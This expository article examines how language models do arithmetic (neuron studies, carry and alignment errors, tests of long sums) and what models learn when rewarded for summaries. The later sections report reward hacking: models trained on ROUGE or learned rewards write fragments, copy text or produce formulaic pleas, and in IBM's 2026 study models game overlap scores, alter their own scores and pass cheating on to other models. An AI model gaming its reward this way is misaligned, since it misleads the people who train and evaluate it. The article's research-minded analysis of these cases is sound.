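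The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one form but failed in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one and changed nothing else. This repaired more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that when a model fails on one form of a problem, it usually has the right circuit but in the wrong state.

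The repairs don't fully support that conclusion. Both attempts used the same two numbers and so had the same answer. The researchers copied activity from layer 16 onwards, and their probes could read the answer in more than half of cases by layer 19, so the copied neurons may have carried a finished answer. In that case, the experiment shows that the model uses the same neurons to give its answer in every form, but not that it works the answer out in the same way. Copying activity from a problem with different numbers would help to settle this, because if the model then gave the other problem's answer, the neurons were probably carrying it. The researchers describe such a test in their method but don't mention it when they discuss their results.

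The study also covers only models with one to eight billion parameters and answers that fit in a single token. The researchers identified the shared neurons using only problems that the models solved, so the overlap may not extend to problems where a model has no working method. They did not study the attention heads, but they cite earlier work in which the heads that bring the numbers together for a bare sum were not enough for word problems or code. Models may therefore share the last stage of the calculation across different forms of problem, but not the earlier stage of working out what to add.

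### A patchwork or a method?

Nikankin and colleagues interpret the model's addition as a collection of partial rules, while others interpret it as a structured method that differs from the one taught in schools. Individual neurons follow narrow rules, removing one rule does only partial damage, and the rules accumulate during training without giving way to a more general method, all of which supports the first view. The second view is supported by evidence that models represent numbers in a regular way, that researchers can change one digit of an answer at a time, and that the 6 + 9 feature works in settings that look very different.

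Some of these findings describe the same neurons, so they conflict less than they seem to. Nikankin's study and the helix study both included GPT-J. If the model used a dial of 2, one would expect to find a neuron that responds to even answers, and a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 could be responding to the part of the representation that tracks size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons typically rose and fell every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even answers in their ones circuit and a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 in their hundreds circuit, where a column-by-column method would need them. They call this comparison preliminary because they looked at only the 20 most sensitive neurons per circuit in each layer.

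Researchers' expectations can also shape the kind of order they find. Nikankin's team chose categories that people can recognise, and the helix team chose the dial of 100 partly because people count in tens. The work on multiplication shows the opposite risk, that a regular method can look disordered when researchers analyse it in the wrong terms.

On balance, the evidence suggests that models add small numbers using a structured method made up of many overlapping, imprecise parts. A table of memorised sums would not explain why one digit can change without the others, or how the same feature could help to date a journal article. The schoolbook method doesn't fit either, at least when the model answers immediately, because separate paths compute the size of the answer and its last digit at the same time. Whether this counts as understanding depends on whether understanding has to work as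 it does in people.

All the full language models in these studies are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the sums were short. A dial of 100 doesn't explain how a model would add two twenty-digit numbers. Models that write one digit at a time have a further problem, because they start from the left while carries come from the right. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model of this kind, has to produce the first digit of 347 + 231 before the others. Baeumel and colleagues found that it had a large circuit for that digit and a smaller one for the next, which may check whether a carry is coming. They found none for the last digit. A model that checks only one column ahead would add most numbers correctly but go wrong when a carry starts further to the right.

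## What do errors in arithmetic show about what models have learned?

The newest models are harder to examine from the inside, because their developers usually keep the weights private. But anyone can give these models addition problems and study their mistakes. Researchers can learn about a model's method from its wrong answers, just as a teacher who sees 724 as the answer to 478 + 356 can tell that the pupil forgot to carry.

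### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of the time 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for just the answer, so the models could not show any working in their replies. Some of the models, including GPT-5, can reason before they reply, but the paper doesn't state how much they did.

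Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program to do the sum and made errors only when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result.

Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers.

- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them had slid sideways. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number slides one place to the left, it becomes 5,555,550 and the total becomes 5,679,006.
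- **Borderline carries.** The model gets a carry wrong when a column totals 9 or 10. In 274 + 528, the ones column makes 12 and the tens column makes 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, which is just enough to carry. A model that misses this carry answers 702 instead of 802. The opposite error is to carry from a column that makes only 9.

Misalignment and carrying errors together account for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude's errors were borderline carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini's were misalignments. Some models also gave answers that were too long, sometimes by thousands of digits.

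The misalignments seem to be connected with how GPT-5's software splits numbers into tokens. It cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end, so 4,785,612,390 becomes 478, 561, 239 and 0. People group digits from the right, so the last comma always marks the thousands. In GPT-5's grouping, the place value of each group depends on how many digits follow it.

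GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so the digits divided evenly into groups of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, the shift was most often three digits, the length of a full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit at a time, typically shifted by one digit. But these models misaligned numbers more often overall, so longer tokens may help in general and cause errors mainly when their lengths are mixed.

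### Why 9 and 10 are the difficult totals

The models made far more errors next to columns that add up to 9 or 10 than anywhere else. They weren't simply dropping every carry, because that would cause errors after a column totalling 17 as reliably as after one totalling 10. The errors also don't look like occasional lapses by someone using the schoolbook method, since 10 calls for a carry as clearly as 17 does.

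Models' errors in addition look like those of a system that estimates the carry from the digits to the right. In 274 + 528, the digits to the right of the hundreds make 74 + 28 = 102, or 1.02 hundreds. A slightly low estimate would fall below 1 and lose the carry. If those digits made 177, or 1.77 hundreds, the same small error wouldn't change the carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern when Qwen3-4B, a small open model, added three ten-digit numbers. The researchers could still read the correct digit from the network's activity in cases where it wrote the wrong one.

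Bie and colleagues also asked whether errors at borderline carries are independent of each other. Suppose a model gets each one wrong with probability p. Its chance of getting all n of them right is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in random sums are borderline, so a 100-digit sum typically has about 20. A model that handles 99% of borderline carries correctly would get all 20 right with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so it would still get nearly one in five such sums wrong.

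To test the formula, the researchers picked sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first error. The results were often close to the formula's prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer errors at the last borderline carry than predicted.

Bie and colleagues conclude that the models use error-prone strategies instead of a reliable way to add. This conclusion is fair for answers given without working, but an error-prone strategy can still be general. The same weakness at 9 and 10 appears in numbers of very different lengths, which a collection of memorised sums would not explain.

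### Long sums with room to reason

Newer models do much better when they can reason first. Mohsenvand, in *Sketchpad* (2026), tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon with reasoning effort set to high. The test had 220 problems, with 20 at each of these lengths:

- sums of two numbers with 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 digits
- products of two numbers with 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 or 20 digits

Each model had one attempt per problem and could write up to 32,768 tokens, including its reasoning. The description of the test mentions no calculator or code for these models, so they presumably did the arithmetic themselves.

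| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | Products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 120 of 120 | 217 of 220 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 120 of 120 | 216 of 220 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 120 of 120 | 207 of 220 |

Nine of Gemini's 13 failures happened because it ran out of tokens, so they are weak evidence about whether it can add. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made their errors in complete answers that were well within the token limit and had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. These answers looked just like correct ones, so a user would have had no warning.

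The forty longest sums contain about 5,200 borderline carries. GPT-6.1 Sol got three of the sums wrong. Even if a borderline carry caused each error, the model mishandled only about one in 1,700. The comparison with the Google study is loose because these models are newer and had more room to work, both of which probably helped.

More room to reason does not help every model. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny model by current standards, got 23 of the 220 problems right when it answered directly and only 3 when it reasoned first. It ran out of tokens in the other 217 attempts.

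Mohsenvand also turned this tiny model into an adder that never failed the test. An ordinary program showed it one column at a time, giving it two digits and any carry. There are only 242 possible inputs, so Mohsenvand could check them all. Because only the carry passes between steps, a network that gets every input right must add numbers of any length correctly, provided that the surrounding program is correct.

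This guarantee no longer holds if the network can also read its own earlier steps, as chatbots do when they reason in writing. Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can then rule out a mistake on a longer run. But the exact system is a doubtful example of a network that has learned to add, because the network learned the single-column sums while a programmer supplied the instruction to work from right to left.

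### Swapped numbers and invented symbols

Someone who understands addition should be able to add two numbers in either order, and in unfamiliar numerals once they know what the numerals mean. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on both, using numbers up to about 20 digits long. They conclude that models match patterns and have not learned the rule.

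The swapped sums are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Qwen2.5-7B got about 83% of all sums right, and for 15% of 50,000 pairs it got the first order right and the second wrong. A person who knew how to add but slipped at random on 17% of sums would show the same mismatch on about 14% of pairs (0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14). Llama 3.1 8B did worse on both measures, but its mismatch rate of 27% was also close to the roughly 25% that random slips would produce.

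Repeating the sums helps separate random errors from a real dependence on order. The researchers ran each sum ten times with some randomness in how the model picked its tokens. Only 151 of the 50,000 pairs showed a mismatch in all ten runs for Qwen2.5-7B, and only 25 did for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 such pairs, so the order of the numbers seems to have affected its answers in some cases.

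The models did much worse when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. In one version, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stood for the digits 0 to 9, so 478 + 356 = 834 became hyr + ive = rih. The prompt gave the sum of every pair of symbols, explained how to carry and included two worked examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of sums right with digits but only 7.5% with letters. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93% to 10%.

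A person given the same instructions could do it slowly, so this is evidence that these models' skill was tied to ordinary digits. It is unclear how much of the failure was about addition, because a model may receive several letters as one token and have to work out the spelling before it can add. Reasoning also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned before answering, got 56% right, far above the 7.5% ceiling that the paper's abstract suggests.

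In the most telling result, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on ordinary sums. Its accuracy on them rose from 83% to 97%, but its accuracy on sums written in symbols fell from 0.6% to zero. When it was trained on symbols instead, it got 31% of the symbol sums right and none of the ordinary ones. If the model had a single concept of addition, practice in one notation should have improved its accuracy in the other, or at least not reduced it to zero. Format may explain part of the drop, since a model trained to answer in letters may go on doing so when it sees digits.

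Giving models the rule for ordinary addition often made them worse. Qwen2.5-7B's success at carrying, as judged by another model, fell by an average of 29 percentage points when the prompt told it to work column by column and included examples. The researchers think models struggle to apply a stated rule. The prompt may instead have pushed the model from a method it had practised to one it had not. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe the schoolbook method while adding in a different way, so a model may well have two methods available.

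### Near misses in multiplication

When small models multiply, they sometimes approximate in the everyday sense, giving answers that are wrong but close. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications and let them write only the answer. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%.

When the model got the tens digit wrong, its digit was still usually odd if the right digit was odd and even if it was even. This was true of 92.7% of 3,542 wrong tens digits, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For example, 47 × 36 is 1,692, and an error of this kind would be 1,672, which has a 7 in place of the 9 and is about 1% too low.

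The model therefore seems to get the rough size of the answer and whether a digit is odd or even, but not always the digit itself. We would expect this if it tracked numbers on several dials, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, and read the dial that repeats every 2 numbers more reliably than the one that repeats every 10. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were instead off by one.

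However, the pattern for odd and even digits was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models. Bolton and colleagues note that the Llama and Gemma models got fewer than a third of the problems right, so they may have been too close to guessing for any pattern to show. Within the Qwen family, greater accuracy didn't go with a stronger pattern. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got 61% of the products right, but only 69.5% of its wrong tens digits were correctly odd or even.

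These errors are harder to explain as slips than errors in long sums. The problems were short, and the model got almost half of them wrong, so it had no reliable method for multiplying in one go. The experiment did not test whether it could multiply by writing out the steps.

### How later training changes written addition

If written steps make such a difference, it matters whether models use them or only produce text that looks like a calculation. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared three saved copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, from successive stages of later training. The first stage trained the model on example replies, the second on preferences between replies, and the third with rewards for answers that a program could check. Each copy added numbers of two, four and six digits, with and without written steps.

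Only the final copy did significantly better with written steps, by 6.2 percentage points. But the difference between its gain and the first copy's gain was not statistically significant. The final copy also sometimes failed to stop writing, and the comparison leaves out unfinished answers, so it covers only 291 problems for that copy and 383 for the first.

A second experiment gives clearer results. Dalton gave the steps written by one copy to the others, which then had to produce the answer. With the same steps, all three copies did about equally well, and all three did best with steps from the final copy. So the last stage of training seems to have improved the model's written steps more than its ability to use them. Information about the carries was also about as easy to read from inside the network after the first stage as after the last.

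Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that training of this kind mostly teaches a model what steps look like. If the steps only looked like steps, they should not have helped other copies of the model answer. But the steps often contain most of the answer, and Dalton acknowledges that the other copies may just have extracted it.

Dalton also tested whether the model relied on the carries it had written down. As the model copied out its final answer, hiding a step where it had used a carry did no more damage than hiding a random step. Hiding both that step and the one before it, where the model had worked out the carry, changed more answers than hiding two random steps. This suggests that the model uses written carries but can recover one from the surrounding text. However, hiding both steps also disrupted other digits, so the missing carry may not fully explain the changed answers.

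### Word problems with the numbers changed

Critics still often cite GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test in which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed details such as the names and numbers in school word problems. Many models did worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models were copying reasoning from their training data.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a 2026 re-evaluation, weakens that conclusion. It finds a statistically significant effect in only 8 of 20 models. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explains part or all of the decline in several cases. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

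Changing the numbers should matter even less for the newest models. All three leading models in Mohsenvand's test were perfect on random sums of up to 100 digits and random products of up to 20, which they can't have memorised. The wording of a problem could still cause errors. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open model, got about 94% right on the original school problems behind GSM-Symbolic. It made no errors on Mohsenvand's sums of 10 and 30 digits, so most of its mistakes on the school problems were probably in working out what to calculate.

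Putting a sum into sentences can also make it easier for a model. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 84% of eight-digit sums written as bare arithmetic and 95% when they put the sums into sentences.

### Slips and missing methods

A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger doesn't know how to borrow, and will get 52 − 38 wrong every time. Another child may know how to borrow but forget to do it once, and get the answer right on a second try. To tell them apart, a teacher would check whether the error recurs, whether more time fixes it and whether it follows from some other rule.

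Researchers can do the same with models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a test that gives models 32 attempts at each problem, in ordinary notation and in base 7, and counts the problems they never solve. One success in 32 attempts could be luck on a very short sum, but on a long sum it is hard to explain unless the model has some way of working out the answer.

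By these standards, most of the errors in long sums look like slips. They become more common as the number of difficult columns grows, they are scattered among those columns, and leading models make very few when they can write out their reasoning. The errors with invented symbols are different, because nearly all the models Yan and colleagues tested on them failed on most of the sums even though they were given the rule.

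Models can fail at long problems even when they have the right method. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven older models to add up strings of small products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven were perfect with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30. If the errors were independent slips, even a model that got 98% right with 12 products would get about 95% right with 30. The models evidently ran into a limit on how much they could keep track of.

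Patil and colleagues call this a hard constraint of the architecture, because models of very different sizes failed at the same point. That is hard to reconcile with Mohsenvand's results, in which the three leading models got all their 20-digit multiplications right, even though long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers involves 400 single-digit products.

The same study also asked models to add a number to itself many times, as in 7 + 7 + 7. Llama 3 8B began to fail at 25 repetitions, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was perfect up to 300 because it recognised the sum as a multiplication. Seeing that connection is closer to what Kvanvig means by understanding than carrying digits correctly through 300 columns.

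People also misalign columns and miss carries, and few could add two 1,000-digit numbers by hand without a mistake. Nobody would take these mistakes as proof that they had never learned to add. But people's mistakes differ somewhat from models'. Someone using the column method has no special difficulty with totals of 9 and 10. Most adults would notice that 555,555 + 123,456 can't be more than five million, whereas a model that makes this error may give the answer without comment.

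### How a model can do research mathematics and still misadd

The same kinds of system that make these errors have won medals at international mathematics competitions and helped researchers prove new results. Bolton and colleagues also cite work on conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős and OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A human mathematician who could not add would be very surprising because, as Bie and colleagues point out, people learn mathematical skills in order, and arithmetic is part of the foundation for the rest.

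This is partly because the tests are different. In the Google study, the models had to give each answer immediately, while a model working on a research problem can write many pages of reasoning, try several approaches and discard those that fail. Other people or a proof-checking program can then find mistakes before anyone announces a result. A fairer comparison would give the model similar time and checks for its sums, and the results with high reasoning effort suggest most of the errors would then disappear.

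Proofs and long calculations also require different abilities. A proof may need very little calculation with long numbers. It depends more on recalling results, seeing which apply and combining them, and a mathematician can often repair a small error without abandoning the argument. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes no ideas, but one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. A model with a 1% chance of error at each of 20 difficult steps will fail almost a fifth of the time, however good it is at proofs.

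Something similar happens with people, though to a lesser degree. Alexander Grothendieck, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, is said to have given 57 as an example of a prime number, although it is 3 × 19. He could have checked this in a few seconds, and nobody concluded that he didn't know what a prime number was. It would be just as hasty to conclude from a missed carry in a 300-digit sum that GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't know how to add.

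## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for good summaries?

Because a summary has no single right answer, developers have to train models on a substitute for quality that is easier to measure.

The simplest substitute is imitation, in which a model learns to predict a human-written reference summary word by word. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that this training does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. If the reference summary of the notice about Mill Road says that the bridge "closes", a model scores no better for predicting "shuts" than for predicting "opens".

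The references also have faults. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 reference summaries of news articles to find out why raters had rated them poorly. Thirteen left out a key point, and ten added information that was not in the article. The references came from the highlights that news sites publish beside their stories, often for readers who have already seen the headline.

### Counting shared words

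ROUGE, a family of measures that dates from 2004, compares the words of a summary with those of a reference. A common version of ROUGE-1 is:

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps.

Suppose the reference for the bridge notice is "The bridge closes on Monday for repairs".

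| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opens on Monday after repairs | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Drivers cannot cross at Mill Road from Monday | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Repairs for Monday on closes bridge the | 1.00 | 0 | 0.14 |

The first summary shares five words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 5 / (7 + 7) = 0.71, although it is false. The second is true and useful but shares only the word "Monday", so it scores 2 × 1 / (8 + 7) = 0.13. The third is the reference with its words in reverse order, so it gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score and loses points only on the other two measures.

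Few people trying to write a good summary would produce the first or third of these, so ROUGE can still be a rough guide to which of two systems is better. It is riskier as a training target, because training reinforces anything that raises the score.

### Higher scores and worse sentences

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained networks on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail news articles. One network learned to predict the words of the reference summaries. They then trained a second version of that network to raise its ROUGE-L score. For each article, it wrote one summary by always choosing the most likely next word and another by choosing words partly at random. Training made the partly random summary more likely if it scored higher than the other, and less likely if it scored lower. They trained a third version on both word prediction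 and the ROUGE reward.

People then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written the summary was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

| Training target | ROUGE-1 (out of 100) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

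Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE score and the lowest ratings from readers. One article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had missed his 100th race for McLaren. The ROUGE-trained network's summary began with two sentences copied almost word for word from the article but ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50, while the word-prediction network's summary scored about 42.

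The fragments probably raised the ROUGE score, because the reference contains "Lewis Hamilton has" and "race", and the network could match those words without writing a full sentence. The network also wrote that Button "has out-qualified", but Hamilton was the driver who had out-qualified his team-mate. ROUGE counts "out-qualified" as a match whichever driver it describes. But the word-prediction network also made a false claim about Button, so the ROUGE reward was not the only source of unfaithful summaries.

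The critics' argument from training requires only that a wrong procedure can score as well as the right one. Here the garbled summary scored higher than the more readable one, so training that raised the score further could have made the summaries even worse. But readers rated the combined version highest, which suggests that the ROUGE reward was harmful mainly when it was the only training goal.

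Other researchers tried to improve the score itself. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) describes a model rewarded for salience (importance) and entailment (whether one text follows logically from another) as well as for its ROUGE score. Raters found its summaries more relevant and readable than those of a well-known earlier system.

### Training on people's choices

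Developers can also use a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. It reads a text and a summary and gives the summary a score, r. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, a rater chooses between two summaries, A and B, and the difference in their scores gives the predicted chance that the rater will choose A:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If summaries A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 points more, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

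The summarising model's training target is this score minus a penalty:

R = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability the model now gives to a summary, p_start is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has become 100 times more likely to write a certain summary, the logarithm is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46.

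In the model that does best on this target, each summary's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If one summary scores 0.46 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 100-fold when β is 0.1, but only about 1.6-fold when β is 1.

The score moves the model towards what raters liked. The penalty keeps it from writing the same thing every time and from straying into kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained to score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to continue stories cheerfully, using a score from a program trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. With no penalty, the model produced text like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

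The penalty depends only on how far the model has moved, so it limits how much the model can exploit mistakes in the reward model but doesn't correct them.

### A model that copied

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI also used this method to train GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. For each kind of text, raters picked the best of four summaries up to 60,000 times. The model wrote two million summaries during training.

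The rewarded model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 98% of its output for news and 71% for Reddit posts. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccurate summaries, but the instructions did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's news summaries and 30 of its Reddit summaries, and found that 29 and 26 of them, respectively, contained only claims that the source supported. For a model trained to imitate reference summaries, the figures were 19 and 8, and its mistakes often came from swapping names or combining sentences wrongly. The reward had therefore made the summaries more faithful to the source, which is one requirement of a good summary.

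Raters preferred the copied summaries to the human-written references for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. This worried the researchers, who suspected that some raters mainly checked whether a summary's sentences came from the source, which is much quicker than judging its quality. Given the same four summaries of a Reddit post, two researchers picked the same one about 61% of the time, but a researcher and a hired rater agreed less than half the time.

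Raters slightly preferred summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences of a text to those from the trained model, choosing them in 60% of comparisons on news and 55% on Reddit posts. High ratings therefore didn't require any grasp of how the parts of a text were connected.

But the model was more selective than that program. It began 78% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". It also avoided copying greetings from the start of Reddit posts. The model seems to recognise irrelevant openings, but GPT-2 already avoided them before the training, so the reward may not have taught it to do so.

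### Better raters and better summaries

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tried again with larger models. They also worked more closely with the raters, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a chat room and sending them regular feedback. The raters now agreed with the researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

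After training on about 65,000 such comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the references 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the references, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which raters tended to prefer. Even after the researchers adjusted for length, people preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way to the references about 65% of the time.

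The larger model also copied slightly less than a model of the same size trained by imitation. In one post, a woman explained that she had forgotten to give one employer her schedule from another job, so she had no shifts that week. The model trained by imitation wrote that she was scheduled for the wrong week, while the model trained on people's choices correctly wrote that she was not scheduled.

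The training also transferred to news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise only Reddit posts, but it summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on reference summaries of news, and its summaries were about half as long. A model that had learned only patterns specific to Reddit posts should have done much worse.

Better judgments from raters don't explain all of the improvement over the 2019 study, because the models were also larger. The comparison with the bigger imitating model is stronger evidence that the training target mattered. But the researchers had no equally expensive set of carefully written summaries, so they couldn't test how much better examples would have helped the imitating models.

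### Pushing the reward too far

Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately trained models too heavily against a reward model. They used an earlier version of their reward model and trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. At first the summaries improved, but with further training people liked them less, even though the reward model gave them higher scores. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

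One of the over-optimised models summarised a complaint about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts followed almost the same pattern, in which someone was stubborn, someone had offered a reasonable compromise, and the writer begged for help.

Tests of the later reward models show how a network can judge many summaries well and still have weaknesses that training might exploit. Researchers swapped the roles of people in summaries, so that whoever had done something now had it done to them. The larger reward model scored the original higher than the altered version 97% of the time. When people made small improvements to a summary, the model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of human judges preferred it 84% of the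 time.

The larger reward model was less reliable when an improvement made a summary shorter. It scored the better version higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time.

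Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a question at the end is often a sign of a good summary. This association may have led to the pleas in the over-optimised summaries, though the researchers did not test this.

ROUGE had similar problems. Its scores matched raters' choices in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitating models, but this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from a model trained on people's choices. When the researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

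A better reward model can postpone the decline. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Over-optimisation persisted, but larger reward models and more training data reduced it. Because the gold model's scores were the standard of quality, the researchers could measure the decline without hiring people, but they could not test whether those scores were right.

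### Gaming an overlap score in 2026

Much more capable models still game a poor measure. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments that a team led by Pin-Yu Chen presented at a conference in Seoul in 2026. The team trained several kinds of language model, including some that write out their reasoning, in four settings with deliberate loopholes. In one, the models wrote summaries, and their reward depended only on how many words and short phrases matched.

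The models learned to write summaries that scored well but were less useful and less coherent. In two other settings, they had to find a loophole by chance before training could reinforce it. In this experiment, the reward favoured overlap from the start, and gaming the score became the main strategy. IBM Research gives no figures or sample summaries, so it is unclear how bad the writing became or whether it resembled the fragments from 2017.

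The team also found that a model that had learned one exploit generally discovered or used others more readily. Models trained on a cheating model's outputs also cheated more. But the other settings included one where models graded their own answers and one where they could alter the score directly, so the result doesn't show that gaming a summary score in particular leads to cheating elsewhere.

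### Where the score and the task differ

Each fault in these summaries corresponded to something the score left out or overvalued. The network trained on ROUGE, which barely measures grammar, wrote fragments. Ziegler's raters had no instruction to penalise copying, and the model copied. Someone who knew how the scoring worked could have predicted much of this.

This supports a limited version of the critics' claim that models learn to satisfy the training target. Training distorts a model's behaviour where the target differs from the task, but can improve it where the two agree. The reward that made GPT-2 copy also made its summaries more accurate. When Stiennon and colleagues brought raters' choices closer to the researchers' own idea of a good summary, training produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones.

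The multiplication failure that Bai and colleagues studied was different, because training got stuck even though the score measured performance correctly. The over-optimised summaries came from training that succeeded in raising an inaccurate measure of quality, so more effective training would only have made them worse.

### Lacking a concept or not using it

A model that gets high scores for poor summaries may have no concept of a good summary, or it may have the concept but write something else because training rewarded that. Similarly, a pupil whose teacher marks essays by length may hand in pages of padding because they can't tell the padding from the point, or because they can but want higher marks.

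The over-optimised summaries were no longer clearly written, but they suggest that the model still had part of the concept, because it could often find the main point. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries "do still reflect the rough gist of the post". When one post complained about a roommate who had secretly been charging a guest rent, the summary was about a roommate pocketing rent. To fit each post into its formula, the model had to work out who had done what.

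Paulus's network is harder to judge. It wrote fairly readable summaries before it was trained on ROUGE, so the fragments it wrote afterwards don't show that a network of its kind couldn't learn to write sentences. But the ROUGE training changed the weights that had produced the readable summaries, so the network may have kept the ability without using it, or the training may have erased it.

An accident in Ziegler's study shows how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. While a model was learning to continue stories cheerfully, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else while the researchers slept. Its output was fluent, and Ziegler and colleagues called it "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The same method with the correct signs produced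 a model that wrote cheerful stories, so the accident does not show that the model was incapable of writing them.

The copying model is the most ambiguous case. It may have been able to put a post's main point in its own words and copied because that was safer, or copying may have been the only way it could be accurate. Before the training, only 6 of 30 GPT-2 summaries of each kind contained no unsupported claims, which makes the second explanation more plausible. If that explanation is right, the reward hid the model's weakness at accurate paraphrasing instead of suppressing an ability it had.

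Gaming a score can require some understanding. To score well on ROUGE without seeing the reference, a model has to predict which words a person would have used, and the names and events that matter to the story are likely choices. According to IBM Research, exploits across its four settings became more common as models became more capable. This suggests that a lack of the right concepts isn't the only reason models game scores.

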